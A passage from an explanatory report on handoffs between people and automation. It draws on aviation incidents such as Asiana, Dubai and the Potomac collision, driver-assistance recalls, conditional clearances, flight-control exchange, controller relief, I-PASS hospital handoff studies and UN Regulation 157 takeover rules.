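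The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot flying's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not adequately describe the complex automation, which made mode error more likely. The crew's nonstandard communication about the automation was another contributing factor.

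GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports the argument that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain speed even in hold mode. Such a belief explains why the crew might not have felt a need to control the airspeed, but it does not fully explain why they failed to monitor it. The pilots could read the airspeed directly, and a low reading would have warned them whatever mode they thought the autothrottle was in.

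The hold mode also had a sensible purpose. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that in older aircraft a pilot who wanted to adjust thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle. With hold mode, the autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and gives up control. This prevents the conflict that most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment failed to foresee, in which the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again. But it also lets a pilot take over airspeed control merely by moving a lever.

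### Driver assistance

Drivers can make similar mistakes, usually with far less training than pilots. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the recall report, the risk of a crash may rise if drivers fail to recognise that Autosteer, the feature that keeps a car in its lane, has cancelled or is not engaged. In many Teslas, a driver who turned the wheel could cancel Autosteer while the automatic cruise control stayed on. Because the car still controlled its own speed, the driver could easily think it was also still steering.

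A driver may also know that a system is engaged but misunderstand what it does. In January 2025, NHTSA expanded its investigation of Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, after fatal crashes in which cars using it had hit stationary vehicles at night. The agency reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at highway speeds, to avoid false detections. A driver who has watched the car slow for moving traffic could reasonably expect it to stop for a parked car too. The crashes alone do not prove that these drivers expected this, since a distracted driver could hit a parked car without having any belief about the system.

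An "on" light would help in the Tesla case if the driver looked at it, but it would not help a driver who was relying on BlueCruise to brake for a stationary car, because the system would be on. Systems that prompt the driver to take over also raise the question of how much warning a person needs.

### Remedies

Airliner cockpits already display the active modes, but pilots often do not look at them. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at mode indications. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes they saw an indication without understanding what it meant for the aircraft. These results support the earlier finding about the missing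 glideslope indicator.

Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the ATA, the American airlines' trade association, calling for near-term action "by carriers or their pilots" to prevent common mode errors. One option is for pilots to call out each mode change, so that at least one person has to read the display. But pilots may not look for changes they don't expect, and those are the changes for which a callout would be most useful. A callout also does little good if neither pilot knows what the mode does. The mode name "Hold" is especially unhelpful because it could easily suggest that the autothrottle is holding the speed.

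Sarter and Woods recommended announcing mode changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often busy. This should work better than a small change on a screen, although an autopilot that changes mode many times during an approach could produce so many signals that pilots ignore them. Sarter and Woods also considered requiring every human and machine on the team to agree to an input before it takes effect. This would come closest to a proper handoff, but they pointed out that it could add to the work that automation is supposed to reduce.

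Designers can address the cause of mode confusion by reducing the number of modes. The 737-300's flight management system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and pilots tended to rely on a few they knew well. In busy phases of flight, experienced pilots generally preferred simpler modes that respond mainly to direct commands. Removing the rarely used modes might therefore take away little that pilots value, and it would leave fewer states that the aircraft could enter without their knowledge. However, airlines want different features, and some modes save fuel or improve precision. Aviation Today notes that some people have replaced universal remotes with a separate remote for each device, accepting the clutter in return for fewer errors.

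Rushby suggests that if even the simplest adequate mental model of a system has many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. Designers could use this test to compare two autopilot designs before building either.

Another remedy is to display what the machine will not do. In the altitude-capture example, the pilot had to notice that the capture setting was blank and the pitch mode was vertical speed, then work out that the aircraft would not level off. With a message reading "will not stop at 5,000", he would not have had to work this out. On the Asiana flight, "autothrottle not controlling speed" would have been much clearer than "hold". Designers cannot list everything a machine will not do, so they should reserve such messages for missing protection that the operator has reason to expect, particularly if it was working a moment earlier. The state-machine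 method can help designers choose the messages by identifying states in which the operator expects protection that the machine no longer provides.

Clearer wording is only a partial remedy, because someone has to read it in time. When the consequences are severe, it is safer for the machine to keep protecting against the hazard until the operator deliberately takes over. For example, an autothrottle could let a pilot reduce thrust by hand but restore it if the airspeed fell too low. This would keep the convenience Cox describes without leaving the aircraft unprotected. But this function would itself be an indirect mode change, and designers would have to check that it could not add thrust when a pilot needed the engines at idle.

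## Conditional instructions

On the Asiana flight, control of the airspeed passed to the pilots, but nobody told them to watch it. A conditional instruction can prevent this because the receiver must verify a stated condition before acting. Suppose the day technician had written "Start work only after you have tested Line 4 and found it dead." Her colleague would have had to fetch the voltage detector to follow the instruction. Her actual entry, "Line 4 isolated, ready for work", was an assurance and gave him no reason to test the line.

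### Gates and contingencies

A gate forbids an action until the receiver has verified a condition, as in "line up only after you have seen that aircraft pass". A contingency lets the work go ahead and specifies what to do if a problem turns up, as in "if you find the line live, stop and report".

The difference between a gate and a contingency matters most when the receiver forgets to check. A technician who has a gate but forgets to test the line is not allowed to start work, so the lapse only causes a delay. With only a contingency, he can skip the test, find nothing wrong and start work without violating his instructions. A contingency therefore needs a separate order to check that specifies when or where, including when people give the contingency to an AI agent. But a gate covers only one moment, so the crew also needs a contingency in case the line becomes live later.

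A complete conditional instruction has five parts: the condition, the person who verifies it, the evidence that counts, the action, and the default if nobody can verify the condition. This scheme is the report's own, not an industry standard. In the technician's case, the condition is that Line 4 is dead. He verifies it himself, and the evidence is a reading at the work site from a detector he has just tested on a live source. The action is to connect the line to earth so that work can begin. The default, if the detector fails, is to treat the line as live and stay off it.

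Senders can easily leave out the default because they are usually thinking of the case where everything goes to plan. UK CAA's *Appendix 1 to AMC1 SERA.14001 General*, an official list of radio phrases, includes wording for one when a controller doubts that a pilot can comply. The controller says "if unable", gives an alternative instruction and adds "and advise", so the pilot knows what to do and whom to tell.

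### Waiting for another aircraft

Air traffic controllers use conditional instructions to save time. If one aircraft is about to land and another is waiting to take off, the controller can tell the waiting crew in advance to enter the runway once the landing aircraft has passed. This instruction is called a conditional clearance, and it takes effect only when the stated condition is met.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, requires the controller to state, in order, the aircraft's identification, the condition, the clearance, and a brief repetition of the condition. ICAO's example, which SKYbrary's *Conditional Clearance* reproduces, is "SAS 941, behind DC9 on short final, line up behind". Short final is the last stretch before landing, and lining up means entering the runway and waiting in position for takeoff.

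The identification comes first so that other crews know the message is not for them. The condition comes before the clearance, so the crew hears "behind" before the words it has been waiting for, "line up". Repeating the condition means that one mention should survive if static cuts off the start or end of the message. The repetition also helps when a crew expects to line up and might otherwise mistake the message for an ordinary clearance.

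ICAO allows conditional instructions on an active runway only if both the controller and the pilot can see the aircraft that the condition refers to. The pilot needs to see it to verify that it has passed, and a controller who cannot see it may describe it wrongly, for instance by naming one airline when another is operating the flight in its own colours.

The aircraft named in the condition must also be the first to pass in front of the waiting crew. Otherwise, a crew told to wait for the second of two landing aircraft might enter the runway after the first, in the path of the second.

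ICAO's format covers most of the five parts but only implies the default, which is that a crew should stay where it is until it has seen the aircraft pass. Some airports reinforce this default with a stop bar, a row of red lights across the taxiway that the controller switches off when a crew may proceed.

A crew can accept a conditional clearance too early. It has to answer the radio promptly, but it may not be able to identify the other aircraft for another minute, and by then the crew may be busy. SKYbrary notes that crews can feel obliged to acknowledge before they have identified the traffic. It advises pilots to say "unable" instead, and to treat one crew member's doubt as the whole crew's. FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015) makes the pilot responsible for accepting or refusing a clearance.

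A crew may also fail to hear the condition, or hear it and not take it in. The controller's only sign of this may be an incomplete readback, in which the crew repeats only part of the instruction. At Medan in Indonesia in 2017, controllers did not challenge an incomplete readback, and a turboprop entered the runway without clearance. Its wing struck the wing of a Boeing 737 that was touching down. Both aircraft taxied clear.

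### The wrong aircraft at Dubai

A crew can hear the condition correctly and apply it to the wrong aircraft. Air Accident Investigation Sector's *Runway Incursion* (2024) describes a case at Dubai on the night of 29 January 2024. A private jet with three people on board had landed and needed to cross a parallel runway to reach its stand. A DHL Boeing 767 was taxiing ahead of it on the same route. A Saudi Arabian Airlines Airbus A330 with 303 people on board was starting its takeoff from the end of the runway, about three kilometres away. The jet's crew had changed to the tower's radio frequency a few seconds too late to hear the A330's clearance.

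The controller told the crew to taxi to the holding point and "behind the rolling three thirty cross runway three zero right behind". The crew read this back correctly. By "rolling", the controller meant that the A330 was accelerating for takeoff. But a DHL aircraft was rolling right in front of the crew, and bright lights around the airport kept them from making out its type. They mistook it for the A330 and followed it.

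The condition, the clearance and the repetition were in the right order, and the crew read them back accurately, but the condition still failed as a safeguard. The final "behind" reminded the crew that there was a condition but didn't identify the aircraft. The investigators found that the controller had used non-standard wording, when "departing" would have pointed more clearly to an aircraft taking off, and that the crew had not asked for clarification when the guidance lights ahead went out. They cited both as causes.

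The stop bar should have stopped the jet anyway. The controller had switched it off for the aircraft ahead, and it was set to come back on automatically after 60 seconds. When the controller finished giving the clearance, about 20 seconds remained, and at its current speed the jet would have taken slightly longer than that to reach the bar. The controller therefore relied on the timer. The crew saw that the bar was off, took this as confirmation that they could cross, and sped up. The bar lit about a second before they reached it, probably too late for them to see it from the cockpit.

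The controller relied on the stop bar to hold the crew, while the crew relied on it to confirm the clearance. The crew misread the stop bar much as the evening technician misread the unlocked gate.

A warning system alerted the controller a second after the jet passed the bar. The controller told the A330 to stop, but it was already moving at 132 knots, and neither of its pilots later recalled hearing the call. The A330 lifted off with the jet about 1,330 metres ahead, at the edge of the runway. Nobody was hurt.

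Dubai's air navigation service now requires controllers to relight the stop bar in front of a crew that receives a conditional clearance. They may switch it off only once the aircraft specified in the condition has passed. The crew no longer has to remember that the default is to hold, because the red lights show it. The new model phrases also include a place for the airline's name. The name might have helped, since the jet's commander noticed the DHL logo on the aircraft ahead while he was crossing.

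Controllers must now also obtain a report of "traffic in sight" if they doubt that a crew can see the right aircraft. This would probably have made little difference that night, because the crew could see an aircraft and believed it was the one the controller meant, so they would have reported traffic in sight.

### Conditions sent as text

Over the oceans, controllers send many clearances as text messages through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). When a clearance is conditional, the condition is often a time or a place, as in "at 14:00, climb to 35,000 feet". Static cannot remove a word from a text message, and crews can check the time much more easily than they can identify an aircraft at night. But they may have to remember the instruction for a long time before acting on it. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, warns in its advice for the North Atlantic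 that conditional clearances "require special attention".

*The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations* examined errors in which pilots left their assigned altitude. It drew on reports to an American safety database, data-link messages from US oceanic airspace between 2014 and 2017, and recent altitude deviations over the North Atlantic. Such reports are better for learning how errors happen than how often, because pilots may not report every mistake and some never notice theirs.

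Related American research found that conditional clearances had contributed to confusion in oceanic airspace. It suggested that crews may be less aware of a clearance's contents when part of it applies later. Crews seemed to have difficulty with the timing of the action, and perhaps with remembering it.

Crews may act on conditional instructions too early partly out of habit. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to carry out an instruction as soon as they receive it, which is right for most instructions. A crew that reads "at 14:00, climb to 35,000 feet" and takes in only the second half will climb at once, as it usually does. A controller can guard against this by stating what the crew should do until then. The British phrase list includes "maintain [level] until [time]", which a crew can safely act on immediately.

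American researchers who compared three procedures for reading clearances recommended that both pilots read the message silently before one reads it aloud and gets the other's agreement. Each pilot then forms a view of the message before hearing the other's version, unlike the hospital nurses whose colleagues told them the dose they were supposed to check.

Putting a clearance in text does not guarantee that pilots will understand it, even when it has no condition. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, reports an FAA notice about late and incorrect replies to route clearances over the North Atlantic. The control centre at Gander, Canada, said that pilot errors and controllers' workload rose significantly after these clearances moved from voice to text in December 2024.

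### "Traffic in sight" over the Potomac

Under pilot-applied visual separation, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes over the job of staying clear of it. The controller should not hand over the job until the pilot has seen the aircraft, but cannot see what the pilot sees and has to rely on the pilot's report.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) set out the investigators' analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

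About two minutes before the collision, when the aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew that a CRJ (the regional jet) was just south of the Wilson Bridge and "circling" to runway 33. Because of poor reception, the crew did not hear "circling", which might have alerted them to the jet's path. The instructor pilot, who was handling the radio, replied almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved.

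Five aeroplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and from the helicopter each would have looked like a point of light. When investigators viewed similar traffic through night vision goggles, they found it hard to tell which was closest to the bridge. The instructor never pointed the jet out to the other pilot, although he had discussed other nearby traffic at length earlier in the flight. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft.

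The investigators thought his reply was probably rote. He was busy coaching the other pilot, the traffic was still too far away to be an immediate threat, and he knew visual separation was the most efficient way through the airspace.

Even so, his reply shifted responsibility for separation from the controller to the helicopter crew. Visual separation has no minimum distance, whereas without it the controller would have had to keep the aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. The controller, who was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, expected the helicopter crew to stay clear and turned to other traffic. The pilot flying the helicopter was dealing with a gusty wind and probably relied on the instructor to look out. The jet's crew could hear the controller's side of the exchange, which would have suggested that the helicopter crew could see them, though investigators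 could not determine whether they were listening.

Everyone had reason to think that the instructor held the duty, so this was not simple diffusion of responsibility. Giving him the duty may have made matters worse, because it gave the others a better reason to leave the jet to him.

The controller had one more chance to take the duty back. Just after an automatic conflict alert, about 20 seconds before the collision, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the CRJ in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller again approved it. The instructor then told the other pilot to come left because he thought the controller wanted them to.

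The jet was to their left, but turning left made sense only if the traffic was to their right, on the usual approach to runway 1. In the year before the accident, 5–7% of aeroplanes arriving from the south had landed on runway 33, so the instructor had little reason to expect one there.

The second question gave the instructor no new evidence. If the controller had said "ten o'clock", the instructor would have known where to look. The NTSB found that the controller should have issued safety alerts to both aircraft, with positions and instructions to turn, climb or descend. It also acknowledged that a question takes less mental effort than a full alert when a controller is overloaded.

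The default, standard separation, would often have meant holding helicopters and sometimes sending airliners around for another approach. This helps explain why people were so ready to accept the sighting. One controller testified that visual separation was "paramount" to running the airport efficiently.

The investigators found causes well beyond one pilot's reply. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the helicopter route ran directly beneath an approach path without adequate protection, and that the FAA failed to act on data showing repeated close encounters. The probable cause, as quoted by AIN (2026), includes the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation". Better equipment could also have made the jet's crew less dependent on the helicopter's lookout. According to the NTSB, a collision avoidance system that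 received position broadcasts could have first alerted them 59 seconds before impact.

### "If not stable, go around"

People don't always act on a conditional instruction, even when the condition is clear and they have good evidence that it has been met. Under the stabilised-approach rule, a landing aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by a set height, commonly 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Both pilots can see this on their instruments, and they train for the manoeuvre. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that crews go around from only about 3% of unstable approaches.

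Pilots may learn from experience to continue unstable approaches. Most of these approaches end in an ordinary landing, while a go-around takes time and fuel and carries some risk. Each uneventful landing makes the next unstable approach seem more acceptable, much as operators learn to check a reliable display less often.

The rule "if not stable, go around" is a contingency, so a crew that never asks whether the approach is stable will carry on with the landing, as the Asiana crew did when nobody made the 500-foot callouts. An airline could turn the rule into a gate by letting crews continue below 500 feet only if the monitoring pilot has called "stable". Without that call, the crew would have to go around. The two rules differ only when nobody has checked whether the approach is stable.

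The UK CAA lists a similar phrase, "continue visually or go around", for approaches that a controller guides by precision radar. It gives the pilot only two options. A gate is weaker in the air than on the ground because, if nobody acts, an aircraft waiting at a stop bar stays where it is, while one on approach keeps descending until someone notices the silence and starts the climb.

### When a condition becomes a formula

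A condition works as a check only if the receiver's answer depends on what they find. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of pilots correctly identify the traffic a controller mentions and report it in sight. The other 5% have seen nothing or have the wrong aircraft, and the more of them also say "in sight", the less useful the reply is as a check.

| Pilots without the right aircraft who say "in sight" | All pilots who decline | "In sight" replies that are wrong |
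|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% |

Before the controller asks whether the pilot has the other aircraft in sight, there is a 5% chance that the pilot has not spotted the right one. If pilots always answer "in sight", that chance is still 5% afterwards, but the controller may stop watching. If that happens, asking has done more harm than good.

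A supervisor can count refusals in the radio recordings, even though she usually cannot tell which replies are wrong. If hundreds of crews accept conditional clearances on dark nights with several aircraft in line and none says "unable", they are probably replying by rote. The count would miss a crew that mistakes one aircraft for another, as at Dubai, because that crew has no reason to refuse.

A better question is one the receiver can answer only by looking at the right object. "Which airline is on the tail?" makes the pilot look and gives the controller an answer to check against the flight plan, whereas "Do you have the CRJ in sight?" reveals the answer the controller hopes to hear. Over the Potomac, even the better question would have failed at the first call, because the jet was only a point of light. No pilot could have honestly named the airline, so the controller would have had to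 keep the aircraft apart himself.

People must also be able to say no without facing too much extra work or delay. In the experiment with emissions reports, participants let more of the AI's errors through when flagging one meant extra work, and a crew that expects a long delay after saying "unable" has a similar reason to say yes. Where crews cannot reliably meet a condition, controllers can stop offering it. According to SKYbrary, some airports have withdrawn conditional clearances at particular holding points or for particular operators because of earlier incidents or higher risk.

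## Handoff protocols for control and information

A conditional instruction specifies what the receiver must verify before acting, but not who is in charge while the message is in transit. If the day technician radios "the line is yours now" and her colleague misses the call, she stops watching the line and no one takes over. Handoff protocols prevent this by defining when control transfers and requiring the receiver to acknowledge the message.

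### "You have the flight controls"

In a training aircraft with two sets of controls, both pilots can be flying at once, or neither can be. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes numerous accidents to misunderstandings about who had control, particularly between students and instructors, and recommends a three-step exchange. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The instructor should also check visually that the student has hold of the controls. To hand the aircraft back, the student and instructor follow the same steps with the roles reversed, and the student keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls."

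The giver keeps flying until the receiver confirms, because having two pilots on the controls is usually less dangerous than having none. The table shows what happens if one of the three messages isn't heard.

| Message lost | Giver | Receiver | Pilots flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lets go after the reply | Flies | 1 |
| "You have the flight controls" | Keeps flying | Waits | 1 |
| "I have the flight controls" | Keeps flying | Flies | 2 |
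| The repeated "You have the flight controls" | Has let go | Flies | 1 |

The giver keeps flying until she hears the receiver's reply, so no single lost message leaves the aircraft without a pilot. If she let go as soon as she had spoken and the receiver missed her first message, no one would be flying. The third message confirms that she heard his reply, so he need not wonder whether she is still holding the controls.

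Adding more messages would not make both pilots completely certain, because whoever speaks last cannot know that the other heard. A further reply only moves the doubt to the other pilot. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The visual check avoids this problem because an instructor who can see the student's hands does not need another message. Shifts in different buildings cannot make a visual check, so they need a rule that minimizes the harm from the remaining doubt.

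In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls first and announces it afterwards. The FAA warns that anxious students can be "incredibly strong" and that an instructor gains nothing by fighting a student for control during a recovery. Skipping the exchange is safe only because both people already know who may take over without asking. Two pilots of equal rank would have to agree on that before takeoff.

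Corporate and airline operators typically have similar procedures, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. The FAA calls its version "proven", but its circular cites no trial or accident rate to support this. The exchange settles only who is flying. A student who accepts the controls has not agreed to watch the fuel, and he may not know which mode the autopilot was in. Autopilots often skip the middle step, as one did in the altitude-capture incident.

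### Readback and what it misses

In a readback, the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can hear and correct errors. For example, when a controller tells a crew to descend to 9,000 feet, a pilot repeats the altitude with the aircraft's call sign. If the pilot says 5,000, the controller corrects the error. The call sign shows whether the right crew has taken the instruction.

Half of the procedure is hearback, the sender's duty to listen to the readback. International rules require controllers to listen to each one and correct any discrepancy at once. But a controller normally says nothing when a readback is right, so a pilot cannot tell from silence whether the controller has agreed or stopped listening. At Medan, controllers let an incomplete readback pass and an aircraft entered an occupied runway.

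The NASA report *Human Factors in Aviation Operations* (Monan, 1986) examined incident reports in which controllers had failed to notice wrong readbacks. In the 1990s Kim Cardosi and colleagues at the US Department of Transportation analysed recordings of routine radio traffic and found that pilots made readback errors in fewer than one in a hundred messages, but that controllers did not correct all of them. The low error rate may be part of the problem, because a controller who has heard hundreds of correct readbacks has the same reason to relax as the technician with the reliable voltage display. The controller may also be planning the next call by the time the pilot replies.

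Listening more carefully to readbacks cannot help with an error that both parties share. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots mishear ten instructions in every thousand and controllers catch six of these from the readback. Suppose also that controllers give the wrong altitude in another two. Pilots repeat those two accurately, so six errors remain. Faultless listening would catch the other four mishearings but not the two wrong altitudes. A controller may recognise her own slip in the readback if she meant to give a different altitude, but not if she believes the wrong one is correct.

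Readback checks that a message has arrived intact, but checking whether it is true takes a measurement or direct inspection. At Dubai, the readback matched the clearance, but the crew and the controller had different aircraft in mind. In the opening example, the evening technician could have read back "Line 4 isolated, ready for work" correctly, and his colleague would have confirmed it.

### Relieving a controller

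Air traffic controllers relieve one another while aircraft are moving, so the incoming controller has to take over a changing situation as well as a list of facts. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides the handoff into a preview, a spoken briefing, the transfer and a review.

In the preview, the incoming controller follows a checklist, reads the displays that show the status of equipment and procedures, listens to the radio, and matches the aircraft on the screen with their flight information. He says he is ready for the briefing only after these steps. The outgoing controller then explains anything abnormal that the displays do not show, describes the traffic, and states which aircraft are in radio contact. The incoming controller asks questions until he understands the situation, and the outgoing controller must answer them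 fully.

The order makes sense because the incoming controller forms his own picture before he hears the outgoing controller's account. If her account does not match what he has just seen, he can ask why.

The transfer happens when he states or otherwise indicates that he has taken responsibility. She then releases the position and notes the time. As with the flight controls, the receiver takes responsibility before the giver gives it up. The procedure also requires her to stay and review the checklist and notes, tell him anything she omitted, and watch for signs that he needs help, so for a few minutes a second person who knows the traffic well is checking the position. Meanwhile, he verifies what he has learned.

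One clause makes both controllers equally responsible for a complete and accurate briefing, which might diffuse responsibility by tempting each to rely on the other. But a note gives each of them a separate duty. The outgoing controller must provide a complete and accurate briefing. The incoming controller must ensure that the briefing takes place and is completely satisfactory to them, so they cannot excuse a missing briefing by saying that the outgoing controller never offered one.

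The FAA has revised the procedure as problems have emerged. Its *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) records a change made after several events in which controllers and aircraft lost radio contact. A later revision, listed in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, directs controllers to keep the relief checklist on display through every phase of the briefing. The reason given in the 2014 text is that people often forget information or cover it only partly when they rely on memory. These documents give good reasons for each step but no measurements of how many errors the whole procedure prevents, though hospitals have tried to measure this for their own handoffs.

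### I-PASS in hospitals

Researchers first developed the I-PASS handoff programme for resident physicians, the junior doctors who look after hospital patients from day to day. Its name is a mnemonic for what the outgoing and incoming doctors must cover for each patient.

| Element | What the doctors cover | Doubt that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Whom to see first |
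| Patient summary | Events so far and current plans | Why the patient is here and what the team is doing |
| Action list | Tasks still to do | Whether a test or treatment is now the receiver's job |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do then | Whether the sender expected a problem |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver's own summary | Whether the receiver has understood |

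The written form can also distinguish "nothing to do" from a blank, which was ambiguous in the technicians' log. When the researchers assessed the forms, they accepted either a list of tasks or an explicit statement that there were none, and they treated contingency plans the same way.

A synthesis requires more of the receiver than a word-for-word readback. A doctor cannot say which patient worries her most, or what she will do if his fever returns, just by repeating the words she heard. Both doctors can still be wrong about the patient. None of the five I-PASS elements requires the incoming doctor to examine him, so a wrong diagnosis can pass through a faultless handoff unless she does so anyway or spots an inconsistency.

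The main evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), a study of children's wards at nine American and Canadian hospitals. The researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. The programme included the mnemonic, a two-hour workshop, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. Research nurses searched records and gathered staff reports, and two physicians classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

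Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harms a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Harm that no one could have prevented hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100, as one would expect if the programme worked by reducing errors. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during those months could have contributed to the fall in errors. The nurses also knew which period they were recording. Errors in taking histories and examining patients dropped from 43 to none, which is hard to credit entirely to better handoffs and may partly reflect how people recorded incidents. Medication errors, about half of the total before the programme, did not fall reliably. At one hospital, errors fell unusually far, from 54.0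 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall fall would have been about 17%.

Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, although written and spoken handoffs improved at all of them. The researchers could not explain the difference, and because they had introduced all parts of the programme together, they could not tell which ones mattered. The mnemonic is much easier to copy than the observation and coaching, but a hospital that copies only the mnemonic may not get the same result.

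### Replications of I-PASS

Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including adult wards and community hospitals (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). External mentors coached each hospital. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always contained all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share with good contingency plans in a clear "if this, then that" form rose from 29% to 78%.

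Residents reported 47% fewer cases of harm from poor handoffs. Major harms fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3. This is weaker evidence than the nine-hospital study provides, because only 58.6% of surveys were returned and the residents judging whether a handoff had caused harm knew about the programme. Doctors who have just learned a new handoff method may be less inclined to blame the handoff. Several of the researchers also hold equity in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

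A randomised trial in Argentina was less encouraging. Six children's intensive care units adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times, in random order, which let the researchers separate the programme's effect from changes over time. Handoffs improved on every element, and doctors spent over a minute longer on each patient. But the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without the programme. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible. Intensive care staff also watch patients more closely than staff on ordinary wards do, so they may catch what a poor handoff leaves out.

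*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar difference between process and outcome. Eight of the nine targeted handoff elements were still notably better 18 months after the programme began, which eases the worry that people soon return to old habits. But readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots did not change significantly. Most readmissions are unrelated to handoffs, so they may not be a sensitive enough measure to show an effect.

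*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) searched for evidence on twelve handoff tools. It found moderate-certainty evidence, from ten studies, that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Certainty was low for SBAR, a simpler format in which the speaker gives the situation, background, assessment and recommendation. No other tool had more than one study. Nearly all the I-PASS studies compared hospitals before and after adopting the tool, and hospitals that volunteer for such a programme may be improving in other ways.

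One trial in that review, run in seven German intensive care wards, used an unusually good comparison. Doctors had a tablet with an extended SBAR checklist during some periods and a tablet with an unrelated checklist, on topics such as vaccination and insurance, during others. The device's novelty therefore could not favour either checklist. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, but the doctors had received only brief instructions. McCarthy and colleagues also report that studies on working wards found small to moderate improvements in how closely people followed SBAR, and that large improvements had appeared only in classrooms.

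The case for I-PASS is therefore good but not conclusive. I-PASS reliably improves what people say and write. Its effect on patient harm probably depends on how often missing information was causing harm before, and on whether receivers act differently once they have that information.

### When a car hands back the driving

A driver who has been reading while the car drives itself may not expect a handoff, unlike a doctor or controller taking over a shift. A takeover request is a signal from an automated driving system that the driver must resume control, usually a sound with a message on the dashboard. Lawyers and regulators call it a transition demand, and the time the driver has to respond is the transition period.

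UN Regulation 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without requiring the driver to watch the road. It originally limited them to 60 km/h in slow traffic, but since 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. It also specifies what the car must do when the system can no longer drive.

| Time since the request | The car's behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Requests takeover and keeps driving |
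| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre if nobody has taken over |
| Until it stops | Slows gently with its hazard lights on |

A minimum risk manoeuvre is a fallback that brings the car to a stop with as little danger as possible. The car must normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately.

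The driver cannot take over by accident as easily as the Asiana pilots did. After the car has made its request, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that she is looking at the road. This check corresponds to the middle step in the exchange of flight controls, with a camera replacing the instructor's glance. The car also records the request and the moment of takeover, so investigators can determine who was in control without relying on the driver's memory.

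At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about another 160 metres. To give the driver ten seconds' notice of an obstacle known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must therefore request a takeover at least half a kilometre ahead if the car holds its speed until the ten seconds are up. It cannot give that much notice when a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead. In such an emergency, the regulation requires the system to brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

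### Available, informed and in time

A car can hand back control safely only to a driver who is available, knows what is happening and has time to act. The regulation deals best with availability. The car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head or body movements, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, then requests a takeover no more than 15 seconds later. It also requests a takeover if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt. These tests would catch a sleeping driver, but not one who is awake and absorbed in a film.

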